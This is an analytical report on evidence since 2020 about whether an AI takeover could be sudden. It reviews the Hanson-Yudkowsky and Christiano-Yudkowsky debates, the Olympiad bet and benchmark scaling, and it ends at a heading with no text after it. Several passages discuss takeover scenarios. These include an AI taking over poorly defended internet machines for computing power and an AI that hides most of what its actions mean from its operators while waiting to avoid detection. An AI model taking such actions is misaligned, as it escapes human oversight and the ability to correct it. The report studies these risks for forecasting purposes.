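# Evidence Since 2020 on Whether an AI Takeover Could Be Sudden

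## The fast scenario and the premises that evidence can test

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about how long it would last and who would hold power at the end. Some expect one system to improve itself so quickly that within days or months it can overpower every rival company and government. Others expect AI to transform the economy continuously, with several developers holding similar systems throughout. The sudden version is called fast takeoff, hard takeoff or, informally, "foom". It ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition.

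The disagreement matters in practice because nobody can correct a mistake in the first powerful system if takeoff lasts a weekend. Over a five-year takeoff, governments and competitors can see what is happening and may act.

### Origins of the scenario

The central idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

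The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in detail in 2008 on a blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between improving a product and improving the improver. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but they do it with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that understood its own design could also improve the intelligence it uses to make discoveries, so each gain would make it better at finding the next. Below a certain level of skill, the system is too weak to improve itself in any way that matters, but above that level self-improvement becomes a runaway process.

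The path Yudkowsky feared most begins with programmers who only half understand what they are doing. They build an AI that is less intelligent than they are but thinks much faster. It improves its own code, reaches the level of a very clever human, works out the theory of AI, and then enters its period of fastest improvement. More computing power could turn a slow process into a fast one, and an AI might get it by taking over poorly defended machines across the internet or renting a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times as fast, but every later improvement would still run on the added computing power.

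Hanson thought this very unlikely. He described the claim as one about a "small project machine in a basement" that could take over the world after about a weekend. He argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small contributions by many people. He counted only three sudden and lasting increases in overall growth over the last few million years (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), with the gains spread more equally each time. He thought the crux was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are.

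Yudkowsky did not accept every part of that description. He expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point, and he said that his argument held as well for a takeoff of two years as for one of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Much of the later evidence bears on this exchange, because what matters is how fast a takeoff is relative to other people's ability to notice and respond.

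### Definitions of slow and fast

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by speed. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes him, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People have since used these terms more loosely, and in this report a fast takeoff means one lasting days to months, too quick for rivals or governments to respond.

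The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead measured takeoff by economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth of about 3% a year, output doubles in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version would already transform the world. In the fast scenario he described, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%.

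According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson with this essay. Hanson had expected copies of human brains running on computers to come first, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying.

A takeoff that is slow on this definition can still be quick in calendar time. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. In the year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, total output doubles from two to four times human output. This is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so total output nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts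 as slow under Christiano's definition, even though AI output grows from about 1% to 300% of human output in five years.

The definition also depends on AI showing up in economic statistics before a catastrophe. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until a sudden catastrophe, because regulation and slow adoption would limit the economic effects of weaker systems.

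### How soon, how fast and how concentrated

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: when AI will match people at most work, how long it will then take to far exceed human ability, and whether one project or many will end up with the powerful system.

Christiano's essay described one camp as expecting a breakthrough within a small group and the other as expecting a continuous acceleration spread across many, which links how long takeoff lasts to how many groups take part. Hanson separated speed from distribution. In 2011 he agreed that growth could become very fast worldwide, and said the issue was how local it would be. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff is another mixed case, because progress in it is continuous but still very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted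 by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and then less than a year to significantly superhuman systems.

Arrival dates are the easiest to confuse with the rest, because forecasts of them have moved so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, treats the date of arrival and the speed of gains as separate disputes. It reports that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 editions of a large survey of AI researchers. A strong, steady trend, which gradualists would predict, can cause such a shift, so the shift alone does not support a sudden takeoff. An earlier arrival can make a takeoff of any speed more dangerous, because institutions have less time to prepare. Yudkowsky, the main author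 of the fast scenario, thought people probably cannot know the date of an intelligence explosion.

Spreading the gains among many AI systems would not make people safe. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that AI systems might trade improvements with each other, in which case no single one would pull ahead. But human brains could not adopt those improvements, so people would still fall behind. Evidence against a takeover by one project therefore does not rule out losing control in other ways.

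### How present-day models gain ability

In 2008 one could picture a self-improving AI as a program that edits its own source code. A modern AI model's ability is instead stored in billions of numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than written by hand. Four terms from training recur in all the evidence since 2020.

In pretraining, the first stage, a computer shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next fragment. The model learns grammar, facts and programming as a by-product, because these help with prediction.

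Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and a checker or judge scores the results. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This works best when checking is easy and reliable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It grows with the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A developer therefore needs hardware, electricity and time to supply it, and outsiders can sometimes see signs of all three.

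Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tracks it by the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. People or AI systems can look for better algorithms without building new chips, but finding out whether one works usually takes experiments, which use compute.

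### Five premises

The fast scenario rests on five claims that evidence can reach.

1. A small or hidden project can reach the decisive capability. Hanson's basement machine is the pure form. The premise is plausible if ability depends mostly on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky believed in 2008, and implausible if it depends mostly on money and hardware.

2. Capability arrives in a jump. The main historical support is human evolution, since human and chimpanzee brains have broadly similar anatomy while the two species' achievements differ enormously. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* weighs this argument against what looks like a low base rate of large jumps in technology. Hanson credited the human lead to culture, which lets each generation keep the insights of the last. Christiano's answer was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for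 usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it all the time, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

3. AI that does AI research sustains its own acceleration. This is the step that Good called unquestionable. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. They point out that it need not follow even from full automation of AI research, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may hold up the loop.

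4. Hardware supply does not set the pace. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described an AI that makes its early gains by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on existing servers. It needs no new chip factories until it is already far ahead.

5. Rivals do not catch up in time. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that AI programs shared almost no learned content, because each had its own architecture, and he inferred that an improvement found by one system would tend to stay there. Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor outruns the second best. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap, while unequal resources and design that turns on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, which he thought mattered most.

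The scenario does not need all five premises to hold at full strength. Yudkowsky gave several separate reasons why the growth curve might jump suddenly, and he stressed that they need not all be true.

The basement is the easiest part of the fast scenario to give up. A hidden project inside a known company would work nearly as well, because outsiders do not know what the company's newest system can do. In Yudkowsky's 2021 example, the runaway AI starts out doing internal work at DeepMind. But in a company, many more people have to keep the secret, and rivals of similar size are probably working on similar things. Findings about the cost of training can refute the basement version without refuting the company version.

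The fast scenario needs either a jump in capability or a self-sustaining loop of acceleration, and each can partly substitute for the other. Hanson noted that a single superpowerful insight could carry an AI all the way in one step, with no loop necessary. A loop can also begin without a jump, on a smooth curve. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to had risen smoothly past one. For the fast scenario, a loop that ran for a year and then stalled might be enough.

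The fast scenario requires at least a modest version of the hardware premise, which is that a takeoff can run on the chips that exist when it begins. If every further gain has to wait for new data centers or chip factories, the process takes years and happens largely in public.

The fast scenario also requires the premise about rivals. A six-month lead gives a decisive advantage only if its holder can use it to gain power over everyone else within six months. Rivals may catch up after that, but too late to prevent the takeover. Testing the premise therefore requires estimating both the length of the lead and the time needed to exploit it, and evidence since 2020 is much more informative about the length.

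### What makes an observation count as evidence

An observation favors one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying someone's prior odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the observation. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a person gives sudden takeoff a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 for sudden over gradual takeoff.

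| Observation | Probability if takeoff will be sudden | Probability if takeoff will be gradual | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sudden takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another year of smooth benchmark gains | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 14% |
| World growth stays near 3% this year | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| An unknown team of ten matches the best models | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 71% |

The smooth year lowers the probability of a sudden takeoff only a little, because people who expect one also expect smooth years before it. Ordinary economic growth doesn't change the probability as long as both sides predict it. The unknown team would be unlikely on either view, but ten times as likely on the sudden view, so it would raise the odds of a sudden takeoff a great deal.

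Counting three smooth years as independent evidence would cut the 20% to about 7%. But if the sudden hypothesis places the jump at a distant threshold, the years are not independent, because smooth second and third years were nearly certain given a smooth first year. Five benchmarks that all track one underlying trend are not independent evidence either.

A rival explanation also limits how much an observation can change anyone's view, as Christiano remarked about humans and chimpanzees. If a gradualist gives a 50% chance to the story that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and this story fully predicts the sudden human lead, then the lead had a probability of at least 0.5 on the gradual view. Its probability on the sudden view was at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 2. Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's use of this point. He held that the human case reveals something about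 intelligence itself, namely that a small change in design can open up many new domains at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Anyone can adjust these probabilities after the fact to protect a favorite view, so predictions recorded in advance are especially valuable. Yudkowsky recorded some in December 2008. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself, and he said that this would count against him to some degree. He ruled out smooth progress from there past very clever humans and into mildly superhuman ability without an intelligence explosion. He also did not expect a large population of specialized AI systems, each at human level or better in its own field, that trade skills and improve collectively.

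## Predictions made in the 2021 takeoff debate and how they turned out

In 2021, thirteen years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued the question again with Christiano, and both could now cite evidence from deep learning. The discussions took place between September 14 and November 27. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined them in September, and other researchers joined later, including Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published the chat logs. Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one near-term event to bet on, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also made looser forecasts, some of which can now be checked.

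### Two models of progress

Christiano expected AI to develop much as computers, airplanes and solar panels did. In the September talk with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". He thought an invention starts out small and works poorly, and that by the time it matters to the world it has become an industry in which many people make steady improvements. The Wright brothers' airplane, for example, had to get much better before it was important.

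In November he put this as two rules that he thought usually hold. Giant jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making slow progress, and many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. By these rules, the AI that transforms the world should have valuable precursors and close competitors. He put the most weight on AI that helps with research. Even a mediocre version would be extremely valuable, so it would draw huge investment, which he guessed would start years before any runaway process.

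Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build general intelligence, and that it depends on parts that achieve little until enough of them are in place. In his November talk with Christiano, he illustrated this with an imaginary investor who wants fast animals. Humans were smarter than cheetahs but stayed slower until they could build vehicles, so the investor would have put money into cheetahs until very late. Similarly, the line of research that leads to general AI might look unprofitable, and attract few competitors, until shortly before it wins. Christiano answered that AI can attract money just by helping the people who design robots, without being a better robot itself, and he expected it to do that much earlier.

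Yudkowsky also argued that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects. In the first of the talks, he and Christiano discussed an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. Such an AI has reason to wait to avoid getting caught, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. The second AI may be nearly identical to the first and appear only hours later. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value.

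Cotra did the most to identify where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours during a runaway process, or a couple of years if it were more like scaling up AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Christiano ruled out two hours. Both men agreed that someone would have an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years before anyone had one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thought years would separate the two systems, because he expected the time needed to fall smoothly, perhaps halving every year. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be much shorter.

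Cotra described the disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence. An AI that is too weak can never do it, so the time it needs is infinite. Yudkowsky expected that time to fall from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to fall to something very long and shrink from there. Even in the fastest takeoff Christiano found plausible, AI output would double about once a year until AI took over the work of improving AI, then in six months, then in three.

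### Go, Atari and what each side conceded

AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's main example of a broken trend. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play, so it was roughly on trend. But DeepMind's later system gained about eight stones more. Christiano first estimated that this system was five or six years ahead of the trend, then recalculated and settled on about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He attributed the jump to how few people had worked on Go.

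Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the stone measure of Go strength in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014. Yudkowsky also noted that no one in AI had announced a year in advance that they were about to beat the Go professionals.

A commenter on the November transcript raised a problem with explaining jumps by a lack of effort. Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people worked on airplanes before the Wright brothers, but many worked on flight, including balloons and airships. After a sudden takeoff, a gradualist could always say that the decisive technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano replied that, whichever way one measures, outsiders who suddenly overtake the best existing method account for a small share of technological progress. This claim about frequency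 doesn't depend on drawing the boundary correctly in each case.

On October 19, Yudkowsky linked to a graph of record results in machine learning and called it "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later, he thought he had found much stronger evidence for his own side. EfficientZero, a new program, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of AI.

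EfficientZero's advantage over MuZero was smaller than it first appeared. MuZero had reached a higher final level with its 200 million frames, so the 2,000-fold difference in data was only an upper limit on the gain. The writer Gwern estimated that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano guessed that previous years had brought about fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. DeepMind published a similar method almost immediately. Barnes reported hearing from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the idea earlier, when they weren't trying to save data, and then ignored it for a while.

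On November 5, Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view. Three weeks later, Christiano argued that he deserved some credit whenever something that looked exciting turned out to be boring. Yudkowsky agreed, telling him "you win a Bayes point," and partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news.

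Yudkowsky also became less confident in small teams. Karnofsky asked whether he still expected a group spending $1 million to $10 million a year to overtake laboratories spending over $1 billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible but probably no longer his main expectation, because so many recent results had come from huge amounts of computing power, which had been much less true in 2008. This weakens the premise that a small project can overtake the large laboratories.

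Christiano made concessions too. He agreed that human evolution, in which one species won almost everything, fits Yudkowsky's view of how concentrated power would become better than his own. He gave about 30% to a fast takeoff by his own growth-based definition, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky thought most likely.

### Why the two could hardly find a bet

Their theories disagree most about events that neither man expected soon. Christiano's rules give strong predictions only for crowded fields where a lot is at stake, and in 2021 he thought even language modeling was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano's view covers. Yudkowsky himself had few short-term forecasts, because he thought most of the future was hard to predict.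 He also expected most years to look ordinary.

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in machine learning, and Yudkowsky asked him what machine translation would look like in 2024. Christiano's median forecast was near-real-time translation about as good as that of a fairly skilled bilingual person typing out what they hear, probably with Google in the lead and little revenue for anyone. Yudkowsky said he would predict much the same. Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 and, if it didn't, a 10% chance that Waymo would operate in about half of the big US cities. Neither happened, as he had thought likely, but Yudkowsky gave no numbers of his own, so the outcome doesn't show which of them forecast better.

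A bet on the world economy has a different problem, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until a catastrophe and so could only win once money no longer mattered. Christiano suggested paying out once the end looked close, but admitted that this was unsatisfying. Yudkowsky named other events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect that either until after people had faced the main risk.

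The debate was hard to resolve partly because Christiano and Yudkowsky think differently. In the follow-up discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Ngo attributed the stalemate to different attitudes toward very abstract ideas, and such differences are hard to pin down, let alone resolve. Christiano said that he answers questions with broad probability distributions and that stories that fit everything neatly usually make poor forecasts. Yudkowsky reasons from deep regularities that he thinks any realistic future must obey. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree in this way about how to forecast.

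### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. The cutoff for gold is usually between four and five full solutions out of six.

Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. In February 2022 he recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They covered the contests from 2022 to 2025, and the AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem. To avoid later arguments, he defined this as problem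 6, or problem 3 in years when the two problems' subjects made problem 3 harder for a machine.

He also wrote down how much he would change his mind. Credit between two forecasters follows the likelihood ratio, which people often measure in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Christiano had given gold 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, so:

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, and log₂(2) = 1 bit.
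- If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10 in Christiano's favor, and log₂(1.10) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

An observer who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Without one, the observer would favor Christiano by only about 52% to 48%, because both men considered gold unlikely. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too much for a bet that neither man had thought much about. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

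He committed to raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40% after a gold medal, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change implies that he thought gold was more than twice as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one headed for a gradual takeoff. A silver or bronze medal would not change either probability, because he thought those medals were much more likely.

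In the same post, however, he wrote that the bet hardly tested whether trends can be extrapolated, because there was almost no trend in this area, or whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked.

### How the bet resolved

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The systems used more time than contestants get, and people first translated the problems into a formal language for writing proofs. Under Christiano's rules, a silver medal earned nobody any credit. He later said that the result matched his expectations about which kinds of problem AI would solve first, and that solving those kinds would be enough for gold in 10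 to 20% of years.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, he set out in detail what would make him concede. He did so on the page of Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where the probability of gold was at one point 45%. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had given enough fully correct answers for gold, within four and a half hours for each day's problems. Under his conditions, the company could not change the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

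OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the 2025 International Math Olympiad (IMO) on July 19. The company said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced its own result on July 21. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each system solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's and the IMO president confirmed Google's score.

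The mathematician Terence Tao warned that contest results depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether a team makes many attempts and submits only the best. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His concerns matter less for the bet than for comparing different companies' models, because Christiano's terms allowed a system to generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose the final one itself, and the contest's coordinators graded one of the two entries.

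Christiano appears to have conceded. Under the market's rules, it would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that it resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky has not claimed victory in that thread. Neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's definition, so Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

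### How much the gold medals showed

The result taught little about what AI can do in mathematics, according to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the first five were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower.

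AI systems could already solve problems of that difficulty. A Google model had solved one rated 30 on a US contest by May 2025, and Google's silver-level system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Publicly available models also did fairly well on the 2025 problems, and one solved the problem rated 25 when it could submit its best answer in each of four tries. Problem 6 was so much harder than anything AI had solved that failing it was not very informative either. Epoch considered reliability the real advance. With one submission per problem, the new systems wrote five long proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer program could check.

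The bet was about medals, so Epoch's argument doesn't change who won. A forecaster in 2021 had to allow for lucky years, and Christiano did. But the argument means people can infer less from the win, because the same models might have missed gold on a more typical set of problems.

The bet was also more a test of how fast AI would improve than of how suddenly. Christiano had expected both slow arrival and smooth progress, and a commenter under his post remarked that people had come to treat these as one view. In 2025 he said that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Others also badly underestimated the speed. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, an easier benchmark, by July 2025, and thinking that other forecasters were too optimistic. But one commenter on the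 2022 post believed that most deep learning researchers would give a probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. If the commenter was right, the winning side of the bet was a common opinion in the field, not one specific to the theory of sudden takeoff.

AI's progress to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. AI had reached silver a year earlier. Wei described models mastering a series of tests, one after another, that take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. No company pulled ahead, as Google and OpenAI reached the same score within days of each other, and Epoch notes that Harmonic also solved the first five problems, with formal proofs.

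Some features of the result fit Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Wei had taken a research idea few people believed in and used it to get a result that fewer thought possible. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was most likely to win, but the winners were general language models trained with new reinforcement learning methods. However, Google got the same score with what Brown called a somewhat different approach, so the result did not depend on a single missing insight.

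Under the rule he wrote in 2022, Christiano would still raise his probability of a hard takeoff to about 50%. But he didn't know then how AI would reach gold. Someone who knows about the silver medal and the tie can reasonably raise their probability by less.

### Scoring the other predictions

| Question | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | At least 16% | Gold in July 2025; one bit for Yudkowsky |
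| Size of the EfficientZero gain | In line with earlier gains | Possibly a huge jump | About fourfold; small credit to Christiano |
| Progress in software equal to doubling the hardware | About a year's worth | About three months' worth | Unsettled; older image-recognition data fit Christiano |
| Investment before large impact | Heavy | Possibly little | Heavy; favors Christiano |
| Competitors at the frontier | Several, close together | One could win outright | Several; favors Christiano so far |
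| World economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Likely | No | Untested |
| Time an AI needs to reach superintelligence by itself | Falls smoothly | Drops suddenly | Untested |

In a passing comparison of software and hardware, Yudkowsky said that twice as much hardware might correspond to arriving three months earlier, and Christiano guessed about a year. Christiano pointed to image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard had been halving in a little over a year. Those measurements predate the debate, so they explain his guess but don't test it. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter more as general AI came closer, so the number could still move toward his estimate.

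The evidence on investment favors Christiano fairly clearly. Money has gone to general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them, whereas in Yudkowsky's cheetah story it goes to specialized products and the general line of research stays poorly funded. Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky citing one analyst's speculative estimate that AI capital spending might reach about 2% of US GDP in 2025. Christiano predicted that computing hardware, software and the research behind them would be 10 to 20% of GDP by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI. That prediction is still open. Investors can be early or wrong, so heavy spending doesn't prove that large economic effects will follow.

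Those effects provide the least evidence for deciding between the two views. Yudkowsky, who expected regulation and slow adoption to mute the effects of weaker AI, said a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations has almost no economic value. Cotra answered that large gains could come from industries that regulators mostly leave alone, such as chip design, software and logistics, and that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips. Yudkowsky doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was less sure of this. World output has not yet grown at a rate that only one of the two views predicted. Christiano proposed a bet that gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, so even on his view this evidence could take decades to arrive.

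It is easier to count the competitors than to judge how much their number matters. The Olympiad tie is one example of rivals reaching the same point together. It doesn't show that they would still be close if one of them had an AI that could speed up its own development, the situation in which Yudkowsky expected a leader to pull ahead.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed more about the size of jumps than it seemed. Christiano allowed for jumps, but said that a fourfold gain in one year becomes less likely as more people work on the problem and aim at the same measure. He also said that one event he had given a 10% chance could not refute him. Scoring his claim requires counting how often jumps occur across many fields, including those where nothing surprising happened.

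### What ordinary years can reveal about a threshold

People who expect a jump also expect smooth years before it, so in November 2021 Yudkowsky asked others to score his view over a long run of predictions. He expected Christiano to win a little credit in most weeks, and expected to win back more himself once every year or two. The request is fair, but it means his view loses credit if those larger wins don't come. The Olympiad gold is his best win on record so far, and the surprise was its timing.

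Christiano argued that progress in ordinary fields is evidence about the run-up to takeoff because the same kind of people and companies work on both. He asked why an unexpected new idea should have a 50% chance of upending the race to transformative AI but less than a 10% chance of upending Google's translation work. If such upsets were common near the end, smaller ones should be common now. This argument counts against the view that AI progress is jumpy in general, but Yudkowsky said he expected general AI to be different from other technologies. If his claim is that only general intelligence has a threshold, then smooth progress in translation or Atari is about equally likely whether or not he is right.

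The threshold might also be hard to see on a graph. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which Google publishes a method that looks like a 20% improvement but also happens to let another project's system keep learning as it runs, which it could not do at all before. A graph of benchmark scores would show the 20% improvement but not the new ability.

Christiano did say that a major AI application would count against his view, even before a takeoff, if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people worked. He would have been truly surprised, for example, if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to making robots work. The closer the field is to transformative AI, the more a single case of this kind would hurt his view, and a case close enough would refute it. Far more money and people have gone into language models since 2021, so an outsider overtaking the leading laboratories there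 today would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky than anything that could have happened on Atari.

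## Benchmark trends since 2020 and whether progress comes in jumps

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI abilities arrive in jumps. Language models' test scores since 2020 are the longest record for checking this, but the same improvement can look smooth or sudden depending on the metric.

### Why a smooth loss curve can hide sudden skills

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The more probability it gives to the fragment that really comes next, the lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls predictably as developers add weights, text or training compute. When only one of these is in short supply, the loss follows a power law in that quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory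 of deep learning, gives the general form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the data. The exponent α is small in many language model experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute closes only about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and closing half the gap takes about a million times as much.

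Scaling laws fit the gradualist view because a larger model's loss can be roughly predicted from the losses of smaller ones. But these laws only summarize experiments, and the slope can differ between ranges of model size, so the trend may not continue. Loss is also averaged over all the text a model is tested on, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill, so a model could go from failing at arithmetic to succeeding at it while its average loss hardly changed.

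Skills can also seem to appear suddenly because many tasks need several correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a fully correct answer, so the expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right | Number of steps the model completes half the time |
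|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | about 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | about 14 |

When a model's chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, it gets only one and a half more steps right on average, but its exact-match score rises from 11% to 60%. Each time its error rate per step halves, the length of task it can complete half the time roughly doubles, so a steady decline in errors can produce steady doublings in task length.

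### The dispute over emergent abilities

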